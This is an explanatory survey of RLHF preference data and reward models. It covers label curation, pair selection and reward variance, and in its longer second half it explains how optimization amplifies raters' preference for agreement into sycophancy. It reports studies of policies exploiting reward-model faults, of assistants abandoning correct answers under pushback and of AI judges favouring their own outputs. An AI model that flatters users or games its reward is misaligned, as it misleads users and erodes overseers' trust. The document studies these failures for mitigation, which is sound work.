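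| Training pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Same, plus reversed labels | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not raise the score above the initial model's. Scores kept rising with curated pairs, and about 290,000 of them were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

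The reversed labels came from pairs the filters had rejected because people or AI judges preferred the other response. If a filter reliably identifies wrong labels, reversing them recovers information that a noise-corrected loss can recover only on average. People agreed with 92% of a sample of the second stage's reversals, and with 86% of the labels it kept. In the final version, adding reversed pairs from the 14 million discarded ones raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Without human guidance, reversing labels made almost no difference, presumably because the filter was wrong too often.

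The experiment does not isolate the effect of correcting labels, because the researchers also searched for pairs like those the reward model got wrong, favoured objective questions and dropped pairs that raters found too ambiguous. The last two choices leave out many cases where people have good reasons to disagree. The benchmarks may also favour data labelled by AI, since many of their answers came from AI models or automatic rules. On a private test labelled by people, though, the 8-billion-parameter reward model matched the labels 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

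Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The best dataset averaged 69.4%, HelpSteer3 68.2% and HelpSteer2 63.6%. Combining all the datasets gave 68.9%, slightly less than the best one alone. HelpSteer2 has good labels but didn't score near the top, perhaps because it is small and leaves out code and languages other than English.

### Several labels per pair or more pairs

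A developer who can afford 30,000 labels could put one on each of 30,000 pairs or three on each of 10,000. Direct tests of these options are hard to find, but the earlier formula for random errors allows a rough comparison. Suppose careful raters would all agree, and each rater errs 20% of the time. The majority of three is then wrong 10.4% of the time. Flipped labels multiply the value of a dataset by (1 − 2ε)², so the 10,000 majority labels are worth about 6,300 clean ones, and the 30,000 single labels about 10,800. If each rater errs 40% of the time, the figures are about 880 and 1,200.

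Collecting more pairs is better in both cases, and it also adds new prompts and responses. But the calculation assumes that a new pair costs no more than another label on an old one, and that the network does not memorize mistakes. Repeated labels also have uses that the formula doesn't include. They show which pairs are ambiguous and which raters are careless, and they make the labels in a test set more reliable, which matters more there than size.

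HelpSteer2 shows how much work repeated rating can take. The dataset keeps three scores for each of its 21,362 responses, or about 64,000 ratings, and the team discarded roughly as many again. With one rating per response, the same work would have covered about 64,000 pairs. *HelpSteer2* justifies the repetition with early trials in which agreement between raters seemed crucial. The method would need fewer ratings if it started with one or two per response and added more only when they conflicted, as the team did when the first three ratings were far apart.

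The choice of comparisons matters less when the dataset is already large. If performance grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, tripling a dataset of 300,000 comparisons improves performance by only about 4%. The money may be better spent on kinds of prompts that the dataset lacks.

### Human labels and AI labels

Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10, but Liu and colleagues paid $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Their raters took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each. Fewer than 20 raters produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or around 100,000 in total. For planning, the researchers assume that a human label costs $0.50 and an AI label guided by human examples costs $0.05. At those prices, $50,000 buys 100,000 human labels, or 50,000 human labels and 500,000 AI labels.

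AI labels without guidance helped little. In a test limited to the first round of curation, letting AI judges filter the pairs raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human filtering. Showing the AI judges similar gold examples added 0.9 points to their result. How much human labels helped also depended on the information and tools raters had. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting model by 0.4 points, within the 0.6-point difference between the datasets used in that test. The improvement was 1.1 points when raters also had the AI-written notes, and 3.2 when they had web search and other tools as well.

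The researchers also relabelled gold pairs in different ways and counted how often the new label matched the original:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures overstate how well the combined methods perform, because people with AI tools produced the gold labels and the AI judges in the last row saw examples from the same collection. Comparing AI alone with people without AI tools is fairer, and that gap is twice as large on subjective questions. For mathematics and code, the researchers found AI judges more reliable than non-expert raters.

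AI labels can also pass on the judge's own preferences. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. Collecting more labels from the same judge does not average out this bias. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by combining several AI models, but models that learned from similar text may share a bias. Human labels are biased too. One dataset contains 100,000 votes from visitors to Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. It gave the best score of any public dataset on a test of human preferences (69.4%) but one of the lower averages over all seven benchmarks (61.7%).

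### Choosing the two responses

In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the gap between two responses' scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a rater prefers the first response. This product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 90%, and about 0.01 when p is 99%. To measure scores accurately, it therefore makes sense to compare responses of similar quality.

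DPO needs different comparisons, because training on a pair directly makes one response more likely relative to the other. If both are good, the model learns to avoid a good response. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined this with pairs labelled by a reward model. A common recipe is to sample five responses to each prompt and train on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Increasing the number of samples up to 200 did not steadily improve the trained models, and made some worse, even though more samples should have provided better examples.

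To find out which pairs work best, researchers picked seven responses to each prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four models on each of the 21 pairings and compared their length-adjusted win rates. The best rejected response was usually about two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing it with a response two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points better than the usual method. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%.

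Pairs of the best and worst responses gave the lowest training loss, so the researchers suspect that the model overfitted to differences that were too obvious. Their recipe uses the lowest-scoring of five samples as the rejected response and takes the chosen one from a larger pool. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but in a normal distribution it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below. Avoiding both extreme and nearly equal pairs therefore probably matters more than hitting an exact position in the distribution. An AI judge scored the results, so a different pairing might do better with human raters.

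### Comparisons of the policy's own responses

Reward models also need comparisons of responses written by the current policy, which developers call "on-policy" comparisons. Lambert describes this need as a standard assumption among developers but says there is little public evidence for it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) provides some evidence. Razin, Wang and colleagues trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the public dataset UltraFeedback. A larger reward model supplied the labels and served as the gold reward.

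| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 58.7% | 61.6% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | 76.2% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 63.0% |

A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would have chosen the reward model that was worst at judging the policy's responses. At 75%, the reward model achieved nearly all of the improvement on the policy's responses and lost only 3 points on the others.

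These comparisons go out of date as training changes the policy, so developers collect them in rounds. Meta used 14 rounds for Llama 2. Lambert describes a typical contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and says developers discard more of the early batches because of poor quality.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF, using a gold reward in place of human feedback. Overoptimization decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. This roughly fits the earlier prediction by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that the gain from k rounds is proportional to ln k, which means the second round adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable, though it left less room for optimization.

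The simulated raters always followed the gold reward, however. Human raters who like long answers would bring that bias to every round.

### More prompts for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also needs prompts for the policy to answer, and these do not come with human comparisons. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added five million such prompts to an original set of one million, but performance did not improve. Their reward model rated the policy's response above a reference answer on about 90% of the new prompts. When the researchers read the responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and had exploited faults in the reward model.

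They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, which were harder and less open to such exploitation. For the larger of their two models, this raised the average test score from 34.0 to 35.1. Increasing the share of new prompts to 20% or 50% lowered performance. The larger shares also included higher-scoring prompts, so the decline may reflect the kind of prompts added as well as their number. The experiment did not vary how many comparisons the reward model learned from, so it does not show that collecting more human comparisons is harmful.

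### Why accurate reward models can train weaker policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, but the most accurate one does not always produce the best policy. The HelpSteer3 team used three reward models to train the same policy, which started with a score of 62.4 on the benchmark Arena Hard:

| Reward model | RM-Bench accuracy | JudgeBench accuracy | Trained policy on Arena Hard |
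|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual data | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| Other HelpSteer3 data | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Earlier NVIDIA model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score trained the weakest of the three policies. But each run used prompts from its own reward model's training data, so differences in the prompts could explain part of the gap.

Other studies found the same mismatch with more reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a harder version of RewardBench, reports results for eight strong reward models used with PPO. The one with the lowest benchmark accuracy, 55.5%, produced the best policy, although all eight policies scored within 1.2 points of one another. *R-Align* (2026) measured a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the performance of the trained policies, but the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%,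 and such a narrow range would weaken almost any correlation. The paper's reward models write out their reasons before judging, and a measure that also checked those reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with policy performance.

Razin and colleagues offer an explanation based on reward variance, which is the average squared distance of rewards from their mean, taken over the responses the policy currently writes. Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher. Suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time and a poor one otherwise. One reward model scores them 0.5 and −0.5, and another scores them 0.01 and −0.01. Both rank every pair correctly, but their variances are 0.25 and 0.0001. Reinforcement learning makes above-average responses more likely in proportion to how far above average they score, so the policy learns almost nothing from the second reward model.

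The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. In the example, that minimum is about 14 times longer with the second reward model. Multiplying all its scores by 50 would remove the difference, and the researchers put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A common scale does not solve the problem when a reward model gives clearly different scores to responses the policy rarely writes but nearly equal scores to those it usually writes. For the same reason, a reward model that works well for one policy may work badly for another.

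They compared the five reward models described above with an artificial one that ranked every pair correctly but had low variance. The perfectly accurate model raised the gold reward much more slowly than some of the others. On UltraFeedback, after one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy does harm, because there were only six reward models and one was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rose together.

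Accuracy matters more as training continues, because policies exploit the errors of inaccurate reward models. In best-of-N sampling, variance doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a positive correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of responses chosen from 32 samples, though reward models with similar accuracy gave quite different results.

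Other evidence supports using accuracy as a guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared several measures of reward models with people's votes on the trained policies, and accuracy predicted the votes best. Scores near the low end of a reward model's range often predicted the votes better than its average, which makes sense if policies exploit whatever a reward model judges worst. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with each of four reward models, and both times the results ranked in the same order as the reward models' average accuracy over seven benchmarks. RewardBench alone would have put two of the four in the wrong order. Large differences across varied tests therefore seem informative, but a lead of a point or two on one benchmark is a weak reason to choose a reward model.

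## How optimization enlarges a bias in the labels

A reward model that predicts raters' choices well also reproduces their biases. Suppose some users state a false belief, and the policy either agrees with them or corrects them. When the two answers are otherwise equally good, raters choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the agreeing answer ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. This gap is a reward tilt, the average amount by which a reward model scores responses with some feature above those without it.

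Suppose also that the reference policy agrees with 30% of the false beliefs, so the odds of agreeing are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. The formula for the ideal policy then gives

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(tilt/β)

At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, and the policy agrees 39% of the time. With the same leaning among raters, the factor is 2.25 at β = 0.5 and the policy agrees 49% of the time, while at β = 0.1 the factor is 58 and it agrees 96% of the time. Below a β of about 0.32, the policy agrees more than 60% of the time, which exceeds the raters' own leaning. Other differences between responses, such as clarity, don't change these figures if they are unrelated to agreement.

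Random labelling errors, by contrast, can only shrink an existing tilt. If they flip one label in five, the tilt falls from 0.41 to 0.24, which is still enough to raise agreement to 83% at β = 0.1.

The same arithmetic enlarges any majority preferences. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify them by several orders of magnitude. In the example, the factor reaches about 3,300 at β = 0.05.

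### A formula for the change

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a general formula for how training changes a behaviour and applies it to sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. The paper uses β for the inverse of the KL penalty weight. Here, β is the weight itself, w is the factor exp(r/β) in the ideal policy's formula, and Z is the average of w over the reference policy's responses.

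Let g be a number that records the behaviour, such as 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. After training, the average of g equals the reference policy's average of g × w, divided by Z. Subtracting the old average gives

change in the average of g = Cov(g, w) / Z

where Cov is the covariance over the reference policy's responses. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it tend to have larger weights.

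For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the share of the reference policy's responses that show the behaviour, m₁ is their average weight, and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. In the example at β = 1, agreeing responses have a weight of 1.5 and correcting ones 1, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105. Dividing this by Z, which is 1.15, shows that the share of agreeing responses rises by 9.1 percentage points, from 30% to 39%.

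The formula also applies to biases other than sycophancy. In the earlier example, raters made more mistakes in favour of confident answers, which produced a tilt of 0.51. At β = 0.5, that tilt would raise the share of confident answers from 50% to 74%, even though most raters chose correctly on every pair.

### Policies that are already certain

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the reference policy agrees half the time, and it approaches zero as the policy becomes certain. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification nearly disappears if the policy is confident of its own answer whatever the user believes, which is true under moderate pressure. The table shows how often the trained policy agrees when the tilt is 0.41.

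| Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |
| 30% | 39% | 49% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

If the reference policy agrees 1% of the time, the trained policy agrees only slightly more often at β = 1 or 0.5. At β = 0.1, it agrees more than a third of the time, because optimization multiplies the odds of agreeing by 58. Optimization can increase even a very small probability of agreeing, unless that probability is exactly zero.

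Training also preserves bad habits that the reference policy is nearly certain to repeat. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a case with two possible responses and, in effect, β = 1. In this case, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the share of raters who prefer it. If the reference policy corrects the user 1% of the time and 60% of raters prefer the correction, training raises its probability to only 1.5%.

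### Weak and strong pressure

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change in agreement is then approximately

p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing responses − mean reward of correcting ones) / β

Under weak optimization pressure, agreement therefore increases if the agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues call the difference in average reward the mean reward gap. In the example, the approximation gives an increase of 8.5 points at β = 1, close to the exact value of 9.1.

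Under strong optimization pressure, the highest rewards in each group matter more than the averages, because exp(r/β) grows quickly with r. Shapira and colleagues show that the direction of the change can reverse as pressure increases. In their example, all agreeing responses score 1, while correcting responses usually score 0 and occasionally score much higher. The table shows the results when 10% of the correcting responses score 3, and when the two groups' scores are swapped. The reference policy agrees 30% of the time in both cases.

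| β | 10% of correcting responses score 3 | 10% of agreeing responses score 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% agreement | 26% agreement |
| 1 | 29% agreement | 31% agreement |
| 0.5 | 7% agreement | 71% agreement |

In the right-hand column, correcting responses score 0.7 higher on average. A developer who checked only the averages, or who trained cautiously at first, would conclude that optimization reduces sycophancy. But at β = 0.5, most of what the policy writes is the few agreeing responses with very high scores. Checking a reward model for bias therefore requires looking at its highest-scoring responses as well as its average scores.

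### The best-of-N version

Best-of-N has a similar formula, but it depends on ranks instead of scores. Let U be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. If there are no ties, that response beats N − 1 others with probability U^(N−1), and Shapira and colleagues show that

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

With N = 100, a response at the 99th percentile outscores the other 99 about 37% of the time, and a response at the median almost never does. Selecting the top-scoring response therefore increases agreement if agreeing responses are more common among the top few percent than among the rest.

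The effect of a given tilt depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons. If responses differ only in whether they agree, the size of the tilt doesn't matter, and best-of-4 raises agreement from 30% to 76%. If other qualities add normally distributed variation to the scores, with a standard deviation of 1, a tilt of 0.41 raises agreement to about 46% with best-of-16 and about 54% with best-of-100.

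### From raters' choices to a reward tilt

To find which human preferences produce a tilt, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting response. Comparisons between two agreeing responses can't show whether agreement deserves a higher score than correction. For each mixed pair, let P be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response. The mixed-pair statistic is

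B = average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over mixed pairs

where the responses come from the reference policy. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the supply of comparisons is unlimited, B equals the mean reward gap. Under weak pressure, its sign therefore determines whether agreement with a false belief becomes more or less common.

This bias depends on the prompt and need not favour either side of a debate. Raters may reward agreement with a user who thinks a vaccine is dangerous, and also with one who thinks it has no side effects. A dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of user would still contain this bias, and the reward model could learn from it that agreement is good in general.

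#### Why a majority leaning is not always enough

B can be negative even if raters prefer the agreeing response in most mixed pairs. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses are sensible, and raters prefer them to corrections 60% of the time. The other 10% are absurd, and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer the agreeing response in 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the sensible responses and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any majority in favor of agreement short of 100%.

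Strong optimization can increase agreement even when B is negative. With these numbers, extremely weak pressure slightly reduces agreement, because most of the early change comes from dropping the absurd responses. Stronger pressure raises agreement from its initial 30% to 37% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1. Once the policy has stopped writing absurd responses, further optimization favors the sensible agreeing ones, because they score above every correction.

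#### When the scores do not fit the votes

Real preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Random flips alone are enough to cause a mismatch, as the earlier calculation with three responses showed. When preferences don't fit the model, B and the fitted reward gap can differ. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which B is 0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07.

They also prove a limit on how large the difference can be. If the true and fitted preference rates on mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and differ by ε on average, then

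mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, a B of 0.41 guarantees a gap of at least 0.18. An average error of 4 points removes the guarantee, although the gap may still be positive.

#### Raters who label their own prompts

A rater who knows that the user is wrong might still prefer agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive. A rater might also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues reason that this second cause should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, since that person holds the mistaken belief. They conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than labelling by independent raters, but they did not test this.

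Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to score how strongly responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, a dataset of votes from the Arena website, people judge answers to their own questions. In Anthropic's dialogue data, crowd workers choose between responses as if they had written the requests themselves. Community Alignment, a project that aimed to capture a range of values, collected comparisons from annotators in five countries.

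When the two responses differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both the Arena and Anthropic data, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The 60% in the worked example is therefore realistic, although these percentages include many cases where the user was right. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points in the Arena data and 3 in Anthropic's. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won.

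The large gap in the Arena data fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their users, prompts, models and instructions. A proper test would collect labels on the same prompts and responses from the people who wrote the prompts and from independent raters, then compare reward models trained on each set of labels.

### Measuring the tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions from a sycophancy benchmark, in versions where the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's earlier one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In another, the user objects to the previous answer and asks, "Are you sure?"

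For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the responses written to support the user's view had the higher average score. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models despite their different sizes.

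The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The 30 to 40% figure is also based only on the sign of each gap, not its size. With 64 responses of each kind, a gap smaller than about a third of the scores' standard deviation could be positive or negative by chance.

Some of the prompts are also a poor test of sycophancy. In about a fifth of the prompts the paper lists, the user suggests the correct answer, so the model isn't wrong to agree. One example prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. If such prompts counted towards the headline figure, they may have raised it.

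The two instructions probably changed more than the position the model took. Answers written to support a user may also sound warmer or more assured, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. Part of the measured tilt could therefore be a preference for an encouraging style. The theory also concerns responses that the reference policy would write without such instructions, and a model told to agree may write differently. The researchers generated responses with two models so that the results would depend less on the characteristics of one.

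#### The sign test

The researchers then checked whether the sign of the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting responses had scored higher. A different language model, fine-tuned from Llama 3, answered the prompts under ordinary conditions, and the same reward model picked the best of N responses. As N increased, the selected responses agreed with users more often on prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less often on the others.

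This result partly follows from the setup, because a reward model that scores agreeing responses higher will usually select them. But the scores and the selection used different sets of responses, so the test also shows that a bias toward agreement measured on artificially produced responses carries over to another model's responses.

Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of Llama trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version it started from. This seems to conflict with the finding that most prompts had a tilt towards correction. A few large tilts towards agreement could outweigh many small ones towards correction, or the reward used in that PPO run may have had different biases. A single pair of models isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

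### Watching the gap grow during training

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested amplification by training a model, Llama 3.2 3B, though they used an AI judge instead of a reward model based on human labels. They trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. For each of 20 values, such as empathy or supportiveness, one run rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. They then measured how often each trained model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

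| Training step | Extra inappropriate agreement when training rewarded the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

By the end of training, the gap was positive for all 20 values, as the theory predicts, since longer training usually moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses. But the effect was small. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% for policies trained to show the values and 37.9% for a policy trained with a neutral judge.

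The researchers had also chosen the 20 values because a judge looking for them was likely to favour sycophantic responses. Some of the grading instructions rewarded agreement almost directly. The one for social harmony, for example, rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. With 20 randomly selected values, the gaps went in both directions. Whether rewarding a pleasant quality increases sycophancy therefore depends on how the reward defines that quality.

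### What the theory leaves out

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give any score to any response, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. With limited data, a reward model has to estimate the tilt on a new prompt from other prompts, and may extend a preference for agreement from cases where users were right to cases where they were wrong. Real training also stops before the optimum, so the figure of 96% at β = 0.1 is not a forecast for a particular model. Overoptimization can change the result further by producing responses unlike any that raters compared.

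The theory explains how preference training can increase sycophancy, but not how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from this stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks, for a total of nine comparisons. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the score they had after it.

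These results are compatible with the theory, which predicts a decrease wherever the reward favours correction. One model family agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training, possibly because its policy was too settled for the training to change. But the results count against treating preference training as the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the earlier training data came from larger models that had themselves been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy could have come from those models.

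The answer also seems to depend on the kind of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models. Models with only pretraining already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more if a professor suggested it than if an unreliable person did. These models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, but every version with later training changed its answers more often. Post-training is therefore a more likely source of giving in to objections than of following suggestions, though it includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference optimization.

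### A penalty for agreement

Removing the bias from the labels would be the most direct remedy, but Shapira and colleagues consider this often infeasible. They instead propose correcting the reward so that the trained policy agrees with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy did. Among policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce.

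They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that ordinary RLHF produces it if the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of each response that agrees with a false belief. For a given prompt,

λ = max(0, β ln(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ and m₀ are again the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. If the ratio is below 1, training would reduce agreement anyway and the penalty is zero. In the worked example, λ is 0.41 at every β, which cancels the tilt and keeps agreement at 30%. When a few responses have very high scores, the right penalty depends on β. In the earlier case where 10% of agreeing responses scored 3, no penalty is needed at β = 2, but at β = 0.5 it has to be 0.86.

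For a given prompt, the penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward of every response that agrees with the user, so it changes only the balance between agreement and correction. The policy still learns to prefer the clearer of two agreeing answers, or of two corrections, exactly as it would without the penalty. The penalty does not remove sycophancy that the reference policy had already learned.

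Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. This version keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but agreement can still increase on some prompts if it falls on others.

Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement during training. An AI judge or a small classifier could do this, but either would have trouble with responses that never openly endorse a belief but support it through the facts they select. The policy could learn to write whatever the detector misses, just as it exploits errors in a reward model. The developer also has to know which users are mistaken, because a penalty applied to every prompt would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

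Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite a best-of-N experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. A language model commented on 300 poems after the user claimed to like or dislike them, and a reward model chose the best of N comments, with N up to 32. As N increased, the user's opinion had more influence on how positive the chosen comment was. Papadatos and Freedman then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognize sycophancy from the reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its output from the reward. With this penalty, the influence of the user's opinion fell as N increased.

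The experiment shows that a penalty can reverse the effect of selection, but it did not test the minimal correction or reinforcement learning. The researchers set the penalty's strength so that it varied three quarters as much as the reward, and did not base it on how often the original model agreed. They left the trade-off between reducing sycophancy and preserving the responses' other qualities to future work. That trade-off is also the main open question about the minimal penalty, because its advantage over a cruder penalty is that it preserves those qualities.

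## Sycophancy and persuasion when raters reward agreement

The theory of amplification assumes that raters slightly prefer agreement. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. The researchers first tested five assistants of the time, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for several kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy means praising a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. Answer sycophancy means changing the answer to a factual question to suit the user's guess. Mimicry sycophancy means repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet.

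All five assistants showed these habits. A hesitant wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer 32% of the time and Claude 1.3 did so 86% of the time. But all five assistants had learned from human feedback, so there was no comparison group trained without it. The researchers therefore examined the feedback labels.

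### What the labels reward

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, friendly or concise they were. Each feature φ was 1 if response A had more of it, −1 if response B did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then fitted

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

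This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap made up of weighted features. Each weight α estimates how much one feature matters when the others are equal. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. A 56% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the favoured behaviour by 11.

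Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. When a user is wrong, agreeing with them makes a response more likely to win, but being untruthful makes it less likely to, so we can't tell from the regression which response raters would choose. The agreement feature also covers more than sycophancy. GPT-4 had to pick the response that better fitted the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe would fit them without being sycophantic.

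### Choosing between flattery and correction

A second experiment tested the case where the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The possible replies were a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a well-written reply that agreed with the user.

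The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred replies that agreed with a user's misconception to corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections with an explanation to the agreeing replies, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing replies 45% of the time. The 95% figure is therefore due in large part to the missing explanations, and reward models often favour longer answers anyway.

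Five crowd workers without internet access also judged each pair of replies, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no belief to defend. They had trouble telling good arguments for false claims from good arguments for true ones, and more labels from similar people would not fix this.

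The comparison favoured the agreeing replies, because the researchers used a reward model to choose each one from 4,096 samples but did not select the corrections this way. The result therefore applies to unusually persuasive sycophancy. Some of the "misconceptions" are also debatable, including one in the hardest group about whether kindergarten is crucial for children's development, and the researchers acknowledge that a few may be true.

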